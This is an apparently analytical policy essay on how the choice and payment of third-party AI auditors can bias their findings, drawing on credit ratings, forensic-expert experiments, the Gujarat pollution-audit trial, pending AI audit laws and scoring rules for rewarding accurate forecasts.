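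The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues report that S&P raised its ratings only on bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer.

A higher rating can still be accurate. Agencies consider an issuer's private information only if the issuer pays, so S&P may have learned good news that it had previously missed. Other research on the same switch found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default. Better information and leniency may both have raised the ratings. Similarly, an evaluator that works closely with an AI developer may see more and judge it more leniently, and a reader can't easily tell how much each contributed to a good report.

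### Other things to sell

In the repeat-business condition, *F* covers everything the auditor hopes to sell to the client, including services unrelated to audits. If the auditor also expects $20m of consulting work from the developer, and would lose it along with the $6m, reporting the flaw has an expected cost of $20.8m. At a 30% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $69m for reporting the flaw to be more profitable than hiding it.

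Several of the studies that Raji and colleagues review suggest that the prospect of other business from a client can influence findings. Financial auditors did worse work for clients that were willing to buy other services from them later. Consultants who advised on executive pay recommended higher salaries for chief executives at companies that also bought other services from them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and it is commonly thought to have approved accounts that overstated profits by $1.5bn because it feared losing such a lucrative client. But one study found that the prospect of other sales did not affect the quality of the independent expert reports that auditors wrote for companies facing a takeover.

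### Scope, time and publication

A payer that controls an audit's scope can get a favourable report even if the auditor hides nothing and everything in the report is true. Suppose that three quarters of the risk in the invented release comes from one part of the system, and that the developer leaves it out of the contract. An auditor who finds 80% of the flaws in the remaining parts then finds only 20% of the flaws overall. After a pass, the chance of a serious flaw is 8.2%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit.

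Companies that sell AI hiring software have had this sort of control. Pymetrics helped frame the auditors' questions in a "cooperative audit". HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the audit's scope, handled public communication of the results, and required anyone who wanted to read them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Raji and colleagues say that if the audited company also picks and pays the auditor, and little has to happen after the audit, a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself.

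The audited company can also decide what the auditor sees. One analysis of factory monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the firm's audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened information and interviews beforehand. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods. An AI developer that knows the dates of a test could similarly tighten its monitoring for that week, although this wouldn't help much if the test measured the model's underlying abilities.

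Publication terms also affect what the auditor puts in the report. An auditor who expects the client to cut a paragraph may leave it out to avoid the argument, and then there is no redaction to disclose. Short deadlines make such omissions more likely, because a finding the client will dispute takes longer to document than one it will accept.

### Bias without intent

In the cases so far, the auditor knew what it was doing, or at least what it was leaving out. In a 2006 paper about accountants, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They called this "moral seduction". If they are right, larger penalties will deter less than the repeat-business condition implies, because an auditor who sincerely thinks a flaw is minor doesn't think it is hiding anything.

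The best-known test of whether the payer's interest affects findings used forensic experts, who assess offenders for the courts. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. They assigned each expert at random to the prosecution or the defence and led them to believe that side had hired them. All the experts scored the offenders on two standard risk tests.

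Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On the measure with the largest gap, the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. A payer therefore distorts the result whether it wants a good verdict or a bad one.

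The experts may have consciously favored their own side in the hope of repeat business. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, each expert first met an actor playing a lawyer for their side, who made slightly slanted but realistic remarks and hinted at further paid work. Still, most do not seem to have noticed any bias in themselves. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that after seeing how their scores compared, they typically said that it was other kinds of expert who were vulnerable to bias. Older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced ones.

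A newer experiment offered participants much less money. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a €5 or €7 voucher or a course credit to judge whether a witness statement in a child abuse case was credible. They told each participant that the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution (which represents the alleged victim) had hired them. The groups' overall credibility ratings didn't differ significantly, but the defence group put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than the accessory prosecution group did.

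Half the participants also had to list competing explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them, but this did not significantly reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert describe earlier experiments in which asking experts to consider both sides did not help either, and one in which letters from opposing sides produced no bias. So the effect is real but not always large, and telling auditors to keep an open mind is a weak remedy.

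How much discretion the expert has may matter more. In the Murrie experiment, the gap was wider on a checklist of psychopathic traits than on a more standardised test, which leaves less room for judgement. Similarly, in the emissions study, competition had its largest effect on the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate.

Familiarity with the client can have a similar effect. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. But a familiar auditor also knows where to look for problems, and studies of compulsory auditor rotation have found mixed results.

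In real disputes the payer also chooses its expert, which makes the cause of the bias harder to identify. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that data from actual cases can show that experts favour their own side, but not why. A prosecutor may have made an expert harsher, or may have hired one who was already harsh. Hiding the payer's identity from the auditor would help with the first problem but not the second.

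Reports can also be biased when their users pay for them. An investor who already owns a bond may want a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply may want a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured their client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were better able to scrutinise the rating.

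### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Rating agencies have long replied that their business depends on being trusted. S&P claimed in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues", and some evidence supports this. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites research finding that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at the two main agencies from 1997 to 2002. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues on theoretical grounds that reputation keeps ratings sound whether issuers or investors pay. It also argues that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than the choice of payer has.

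In the repeat-business condition, damage to the auditor's reputation counts as part of the penalty. Suppose the auditor has nine other clients worth $6m each and would lose half of that income if exposed. The penalty is then $27m, and a 30% chance of exposure makes the expected cost $8.1m. That exceeds the $4.8m cost of honesty, so the auditor reports the flaw even without the threat of a regulator's fine.

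But this assumes the other clients want a strict auditor. They will if customers and regulators can tell which auditors are too lenient, because a pass from a lenient auditor is then worth little. If customers and regulators can't tell, a reputation for leniency brings in business. The argument also assumes that errors come to light while they still matter. Many corporate bonds get their first rating 10 or 20 years before they mature, so a rating agency can be wrong for years before anyone is sure of it.

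Concern for reputation also has to make careful work profitable. In the invented release, a careful auditor gives a false pass in 2% of audits and an idle one in 10%. If 30% of false passes come to light, idleness raises the chance of being exposed by 2.4 percentage points per audit. With $30m of future profit at stake, that is an expected loss of $720,000, more than the $500,000 cost of doing the work. If competition halves the future profit, the expected loss falls to $360,000, and careful work costs more than the loss it prevents.

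Becker and Milbourn tested whether this happens in practice, using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In industries where Fitch's share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to bonds' market prices.

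S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade", but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse in industries where Fitch had grown, which suggests that defaults there were not simply harder to predict. Shopping is also an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Weaker reputational incentives are therefore the most plausible cause, though the evidence is indirect.

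More competition doesn't always make verdicts worse. Becker and Milbourn cite work finding that ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P became the second agency to offer them, and that competition improves the work of stock analysts. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, and their short-term predictions soon turn out right or wrong. Their reputations depend on accuracy in a way that a rating agency's or an AI auditor's often doesn't.

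A legal requirement to get an audit could also weaken reputation as a check on auditors. If developers need a certificate to release a model, they will buy one even if no customer believes it, and they will have little reason to pay extra for an auditor people trust.

### What carries over to AI

Evaluating AI models is more like rating structured products, which are bonds backed by pools of mortgages and other loans, than like rating ordinary corporate bonds. Agencies can rate a large company from its public accounts, so the company gains little by refusing to cooperate. An issuer of structured products could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information, and an AI developer can do the same before it releases a model. After release, outsiders can test the model through its public interface and publish their findings, much as agencies can rate a company that hasn't hired them. They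 can't test models that the developer uses only internally.

The structured-product market also depended on a small number of clients. In one sample that the US securities regulator examined, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in bonds backed by risky mortgages. There are fewer frontier AI developers than that, so an evaluator that offends one of them loses a large part of its possible work. But having few evaluators may help, because a developer that drops one after a bad report has few alternatives.

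The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI audits, because a report on whether a model could help someone build a weapon has no equivalent of a fifth of a rating category. Some AI evaluators take no fee from developers, and many of their staff took the job because they worry about AI, which could make them too harsh rather than too lenient. Some expert readers also enjoy finding mistakes in published AI evaluations, but they can't check evidence they aren't allowed to see.

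The direction of the effects is a safer guess. Judging from the forensic and emissions studies, the payer's interest should influence a benchmark score with fixed marking rules less than it influences judgement calls, such as whether a safeguard is "adequate" or whether the auditor has tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacks it. Frontier audits involve many such calls.

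There seem to be no published estimates for AI of the quantities in the repeat-business condition, such as how often developers drop an evaluator after an adverse report, how many evaluations they commission and never release, and how likely a missed flaw is to come to light. The strongest evidence that payment itself changes audit results comes from outside AI, in a randomised trial with auditors of factory pollution in Gujarat.

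Researchers could fairly easily run a version of the forensic experiment with AI evaluators. They would give experienced evaluators the same test logs and safety documents, tell half that the developer had hired them and half that an insurer had, and ask whether the model was fit for release. This would measure only the effect of a brief, fictitious engagement. Depending on a developer for access over several years could have a larger effect, but to measure it, researchers would need developers to disclose which evaluators they had stopped inviting and what those evaluators had found beforehand.

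## Taking the choice and payment of auditors away from developers

An auditor has little reason to please a developer that did not hire it and cannot hire it next time. One way to do this is to pay every auditor the same fee from a common fund and assign audits by lottery. Someone else then checks a sample of the audits by repeating them. Economists tested this combination on factories in Gujarat, and it cut false reports by about 80%. The AI laws passed or proposed so far mostly leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

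### How the four parts work together

In the hypothetical release, a lenient auditor did better partly because the developer renewed its contract after a pass. If the auditor's next job instead comes from a random draw among all qualified auditors, its $6m of future work no longer depends on the verdict. But an auditor that skips the work still saves the $0.5m cost of the audit.

Paying auditors from a common fund stops developers from using the fee as a reward or a threat. Otherwise, even a developer with an assigned auditor could haggle, pay late or offer extra for a pass. Developers can supply the money, as long as the amount each owes doesn't depend on the verdict or the auditor.

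The fee also has to be fixed, and high enough to cover the work. If auditors compete on price, the lowest bid will tend to come from whoever plans to do the least. But an auditor can still take a generous fee and do nothing.

Back-checks are meant to deal with idleness. Suppose the fund sends someone to repeat 20% of audits without warning, and expels any auditor who is found not to have done the work. If a back-check always exposes an idle auditor, idleness saves the auditor $0.5m but costs an expected $1.2m in future assignments. Checking more than one audit in 12 would be enough to make idleness unprofitable.

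Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explain why back-checks, higher fees and random assignment are each weak alone. If companies still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business, and back-checks do little to change that. If the fee goes up but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. And assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for an honest audit.

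### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court set up India's first system of third-party environmental audits in 1996. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports, and it could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

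Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

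The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random came under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules, and the plant had to accept it. A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of what it found. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots in the plant, usually about ten days later. Auditors knew that these checks happened but not when.

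In the first year nobody told the auditors what would happen after a bad back-check, though they may have guessed that they could lose future assignments. In the second year their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

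Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of untreated plants without warning the auditors. This let them compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, and auditors wrongly reported another 29% as compliant.

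The new system reduced that 29% by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some false reporting remained. For soot and dust, 39% of readings by auditors under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

The auditors' incentives are the most likely reason for this result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treated plant than at an untreated one. These firms had the same staff and equipment at both kinds of plant, so differences in auditor quality don't explain the result.

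The treated plants also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, the treated plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than the untreated plants'. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction was mostly in water pollution. A few untreated plants with extremely high readings account for part of the average effect, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

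The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. They probably did so because the board was more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports therefore changed the behaviour of plants that expected the board to act on them. An honest AI audit may similarly change little if nobody is prepared to stop a release.

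Neither system got every plant to submit an audit. In a typical year about 30% did not, even though the penalty could be closure. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some of the dirtiest plants were among them under the old system. Assigning auditors at random doesn't stop companies from avoiding the audit altogether.

### Which part did the work

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because treated plants got all the parts together. Testing the draw, the fixed fee and the back-checks separately would have required many more plants, and the researchers thought some parts would do little alone.

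The bonus's effect is the easiest to judge separately, because the bonus came a year after the other changes. Treated auditors already reported more pollution than the others in the first year, so the package had some effect without a bonus. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the trend and to the untreated plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. But the researchers didn't randomise who got the bonus, and another change at the start of 2010 could have caused the jump.

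The evidence for back-checks is weaker. When an audit firm had recently been back-checked at an untreated plant, its reports on other untreated plants became more accurate, presumably because it realised that somebody might check those too.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have stopped auditors from making up readings. The researchers estimated that measuring pollution properly added about 26,000 rupees to the costs of an auditor that had previously skipped it, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor with average costs and fees who cared only about that year's money would have kept making up readings. Some auditors had lower costs, and some may have worried about losing their place in the scheme or their certificate.

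Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that its effects could fade over a longer period, for example if back-checkers colluded with auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor regulators can influence which auditor a plant gets, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL gives no later figures on the auditors' accuracy, so it is hard to know whether the improvement lasted.

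### Two designs for AI

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a shared fund close to Gujarat's common pool. Each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate the contribution at $10m to $50m per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

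The money looks sufficient. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit costs no more than $600,000, so one company's $10m would pay for at least 16, or for continuous auditing at several million dollars a year. But Koivula and Tlaie let the fund choose assessors at its discretion, whereas Gujarat drew lots. They also don't propose anything quite like back-checks, though they mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important decisions. That can catch honest mistakes, but if the second person works for the same assessor, it is weaker than having an outsider repeat the work.

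Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose instead that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark, who works at Anthropic, first published the idea in 2019. They argue that legislatures can't translate their aims into technical rules fast enough, and that leaving the rules to industry puts decisions about public values in private hands. They also argue that competition between private regulators would drive investment in better methods of oversight, which they doubt the public sector would build.

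Under this plan the company still chooses its regulator, and competition could reward leniency as well as good technology. New York's garages also needed a state licence, and they passed more cars when they had rivals nearby. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit the private regulators and hold them to the required outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials could compare accident rates across thousands of vehicles. Judging regulators by outcomes is much harder when the risk is an AI-assisted biological attack, which may never happen even under a careless regulator. The government could instead assign licensed regulators to companies at random, but then a regulator that developed a better method wouldn't win more clients, and this would remove much of the competition Hadfield and Clark want.

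The private bodies in most recent American proposals are called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Fathom, the main advocate of IVOs, describes a market of licensed experts who check AI systems against the government's safety standards in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal clarity. Fathom would make verification compulsory where the risks are catastrophic, but concedes that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary verification. In spring 2026 Virginia ordered a study of IVOs and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot.

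An IVO can still have the conflict of interest in the earlier examples, because a licence doesn't determine who picks or pays the auditor. According to Fathom, Anthropic's proposal includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's would have developers hire their own auditors.

### Few auditors and many secrets

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they offered to do more audits at treated plants than the researchers needed. Measuring smoke from a boiler is standard work that any certified team can do. AI has a few dozen evaluators with different specialities, and only a handful may be able to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Assigning AI auditors at random would require a separate draw for each speciality, sometimes among two or three evaluators.

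Even with only three auditors to choose from, picking one at random stops the developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with the next contract. The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem for back-checks. In Gujarat, the back-checkers came from colleges that never competed to audit these plants. In AI, the back-checker would probably be a rival of the first evaluator or a friend of its staff, and its own work might be back-checked next.

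AI auditors also could not change as often as Gujarat's. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An AI evaluator with an employee's access may need months to learn where the relevant logs are. An evaluator assigned at random for three years could use that knowledge without needing the developer to approve a renewal, though the evaluator and developer might still become friendly.

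Secrecy raises a more difficult problem, because a lottery may assign a developer an auditor it has good reason to keep out, such as one who also works for a competitor or has poor computer security. But if the developer can refuse without giving a reason, it regains some control over who audits it. Suppose three auditors catch 90%, 80% and 40% of flaws. A fair draw catches 70% on average. If the developer can exclude one auditor before the draw, it will exclude the strictest, and the average falls to 60%. A developer should therefore have to give a specific reason for objecting, and somebody else should decide whether it is good enough. OpenAI's current pilots fall well short of this, because the company approves individual members of an assessor's team.

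### A flat fee and hidden effort

A second team can check a factory audit within days by repeating its measurements. Often nobody can check a pass on an AI model this way, so an auditor who skips the work is much harder to catch.

Suppose back-checkers in the invented release repeat the whole audit but compare only the verdicts. An idle auditor passes every model, so a back-check contradicts it only if the model is flawed and the back-checker finds the flaw, which happens 8% of the time. A back-check contradicts a careful auditor 1.6% of the time, because careful auditors sometimes miss flaws too. If the fund back-checks 20% of audits, idleness raises the chance of a contradiction by only 1.28 percentage points. An idle auditor with $6m of future work to lose therefore has an expected loss of about $77,000, far less than the $500,000 it saves by being idle. Even if the fund repeated every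 audit, the expected loss would be only $384,000.

A fund should check an auditor's work rather than its verdict. A back-checker could ask for the full test records and rerun a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, which the developer would have to preserve. If the auditor invented its results, the rerun should reveal it fairly quickly. This method suits tests with fixed scoring, but it is less useful for judging whether an auditor tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, because there is no second score to compare. A flat fee will probably buy competent routine testing, but less of the ingenuity that frontier audits also need.

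### Who controls the fund

A fund protects auditors from individual developers, but developers could try to influence the fund. If they got it to favour lenient auditors, every developer's audits would be weaker. This might be worse than the present arrangement, in which a developer that finds a lenient auditor weakens only its own audits.

Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to gather the first members and provide the initial funding. This is practical because the Forum already has a safety fund to build on. But it gives the companies under assessment a large role in designing the institution that will choose their assessors. And as long as contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assessor can threaten to stop paying.

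Assigning auditors by lot limits what a captured fund can do, because nobody can choose an easy auditor for a particular developer. But the fund's managers would still decide who enters the draw, how much an audit pays and what it covers. They could set the fee so low that careful auditors drop out. A fund with public rules on these points and a compulsory levy would be harder to capture, though the industry could still lobby the officials who set the levy.

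### What the laws say

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed American bill on AI audits, would require an annual outside audit of developers with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years. Developers with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. The bill was still in committee in early September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

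Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires annual audits of very large online platforms and search engines. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organizations (IVOs).

| Law or bill | Who chooses and pays | Fees | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | Payment can't depend on the results | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
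| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer hires a licensed IVO | The regulator writes the funding rules | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | No fee that depends on the result | No related non-audit work for 12 months before or after; at most ten consecutive years |
| California SB 813 | The developer may hire an IVO | Reasonable market rates; payment can't depend on the results | The IVO can't depend on the developer for its operations or management |

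None of these takes the choice of auditor away from the company. The fee rules are sensible, but they wouldn't have changed anything in the invented release, because the developer already paid the same fee for either verdict. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out unsafe, which may discourage some leniency.

The rules on other ties leave gaps too. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "financial interest". The bill would surely disqualify an evaluator that owned shares in a developer, but it is much less clear whether selling Claude gives Accenture a financial interest in Anthropic. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a federal watchdog would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. Its reports might reveal such cases, but only after the audits had taken place.

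According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over third-party audits and independent verification. Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are listed among the state laws this clause is aimed at. So if the federal bill passed in this form, a state could not require developers to accept an auditor drawn by lot.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that it specifies when companies need independent assessments. A developer that signs the code appoints its own evaluators, and the code makes an exception if the developer searched early but found no one qualified. Because so few evaluators are available, that exception could matter a good deal.

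The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The summary on the same page still calls it a proposed law and describes a state commission that isn't in the final text. The Office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on 1 January. California's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, and no developer has to use one.

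A companion law, AB 1405, became Chapter 178 the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Earlier versions had rules on auditors' ties to companies that sounded stricter. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a version that barred auditors from auditing companies in which they had certain financial interests. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises another that dealt with auditors whom the company had employed in the previous 12 months. These provisions may have changed before the governor signed the bill.

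### What a ban on contingent fees rules out

Lawmakers have good reason to forbid developers from paying auditors more for a pass, which is what people usually think of as a contingent fee. But the bans, as worded, also cover developers that want to pay for accuracy.

Suppose a developer offered its auditor an extra $1m whenever a back-check agreed with the auditor's verdict. The auditor would lose the bonus for a false pass or a false alarm, so it would have a reason to be accurate. But if the back-check found a flaw, an adverse verdict would earn $1m more than a pass. The payment would therefore depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to make "any payment, or the amount of any payment" conditional on the results of its annual audit. Gujarat's bonus would have broken the same rule if the plants had paid it, because an auditor who reported a different reading could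 have received a different fee.

The bill's ban applies to the developer, so a regulator or a common fund could still pay for accuracy. SB 813 may be stricter. It lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that make "any payment" depend on the results. The context suggests that this means payments from that company, but the literal wording could cover a bonus from anyone. California's agency should clarify which meaning applies when it writes the criteria.

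There is still a good case for giving developers no role in accuracy bonuses. A developer that designed the bonus could choose to back-check only adverse audits. Auditors would then earn the bonus automatically for a pass but have to defend any flaw they reported. In Gujarat, the researchers chose which readings to check and paid the bonus from their own pool, so the plants had no say in either.

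## Paying auditors according to whether they turn out right

The bonus in Gujarat depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched a back-check. Whoever pays for an AI audit could instead wait to see what goes wrong after the release, and pay the auditor according to how well the report predicted it. This method suits AI auditors less well than weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, because the AI flaws that matter most are rare and can stay hidden for years.

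### Why a squared error rewards honesty

Suppose the auditor has to state the probability that a model has a serious flaw, instead of passing or failing it. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates the auditor's payment from this probability and what later happens. The rule is "proper" if the auditor can always expect the most money by stating the probability it believes.

The best-known proper rule is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule. Let *r* be the probability that the auditor states, and let *x* be 1 if the model turns out to have a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor receives

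*A* − *K* × (*r* − *x*)²,

where *A* is the payment for a perfect forecast and *K* sets the price of errors. If the auditor believes that the chance of a flaw is *p*, it expects a squared error of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*r* − *p*)² is zero if the auditor states its true belief and positive otherwise, so the auditor expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. An auditor that believes the chance is 30% and says so has an expected error of 0.21. If it says 5% to please the developer, its expected error rises to 0.27.

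The error must be squared because, if the payer charged for the plain difference between *r* and *x*, an auditor who believed the chance was 30% would do best by stating zero.

The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how uncertain the auditor is. It is largest when *p* is 50% and falls to zero when the auditor is sure either way. An auditor can shrink it only by finding out more about the model, so the formula rewards work as well as honesty.

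### The price of a rare flaw

In the invented release, 10% of models have a serious flaw. We assume for now that everyone eventually learns whether each model was flawed. An idle auditor can honestly state a 10% chance of a flaw for every model, and its average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.090. A careful auditor finds a flaw in 8% of audits and is then certain. In the other 92% it states a 2.2% chance, and its average squared error over all audits is about 0.020. Careful work therefore reduces the error by 0.070 and costs $0.5m, so *K* has to be at least $7.1m for the work to pay.

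If only 1% of models have a flaw, the idle auditor's error is 0.0099 and the careful auditor's is 0.0020. *K* then has to be about $63m, because the audit costs the same and is just as thorough as before but finds a flaw only a tenth as often.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) works out which proper scoring rule gives the strongest incentive to work when the payer caps the payment. Under the best rule in the example, the auditor in effect chooses between two bets. It can warn of a flaw and collect a large prize if the model has one, or say there is no flaw and collect a small prize if the model has none. It gets nothing if it is wrong.

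| | Flaws in 10% of models | Flaws in 1% of models |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule: smallest *K* that makes work pay | $7.1m | $63m |
| Two bets: prize for a correct warning | $6.25m | $62.5m |
| Two bets: prize for a correct reassurance | $0.69m | $0.63m |
| Two bets: average payment to a careful auditor | $1.125m | $1.125m |

Even the best rule requires a prize of $62.5m when flaws are rare, so a cleverer formula doesn't reduce the stakes much. But the average cost of the two bets stays the same, because the payer pays the large prize less often. At a 1% flaw rate, a careful auditor would win it about once in 125 audits.

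To set the prizes for the two bets, the payer has to know how common flaws are. If it assumes 1% and the true rate is 2%, an auditor who does no work and warns about every model earns $1.25m per audit on average, more than a careful auditor has left after paying for the work. The quadratic rule doesn't require the payer to know the flaw rate, and Li and colleagues show that it comes within a fixed factor of the best that any rule can guarantee without that knowledge.

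### Auditors too small to pay a penalty

Under the quadratic rule with *K* at $7.1m, an auditor who states a 2.2% chance of a flaw in a model that turns out to have one loses $6.8m. A careful auditor loses this much in 2% of audits. If *A* is $2m, the auditor then owes the payer $4.8m. At a 1% flaw rate, the auditor would owe about $61m, more than Vals AI's $40m funding round.

The payer could raise *A* until the auditor never owed anything, but then it would pay about $7m on average for work that costs $0.5m, or $63m if flaws were rare. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, look for the cheapest contract under which the expert never has to pay money back, a condition economists call limited liability. With the example's figures, this contract is again the pair of bets, and it still costs $1.125m per audit, more than twice the cost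 of the work. An idle auditor could earn $0.625m by guessing, so the payer has to let a careful auditor keep at least that much after costs.

### Warnings that nobody tests

If an auditor warns of a flaw and the developer repairs it before release, a payer who checks only the released model will score the correct warning as completely wrong. If the payer instead pays a flat fee for warnings and leaves them unscored, the auditor can avoid all risk by warning about everything.

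The same difficulty arises wherever a forecast affects the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule always makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy. According to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the known remedy is to choose partly at random, giving every option some chance of being chosen, and to adjust the payments so that the forecaster has no stake in which option is chosen.

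For AI audits, this would mean occasionally releasing a model without repairing it after a serious warning. If the payer did this after one warning in 100, it would have to multiply the scores from those releases by 100 to make up for the warnings it never tested. The $7.1m at stake would become $710m, and the public would bear the harm from a known flaw.

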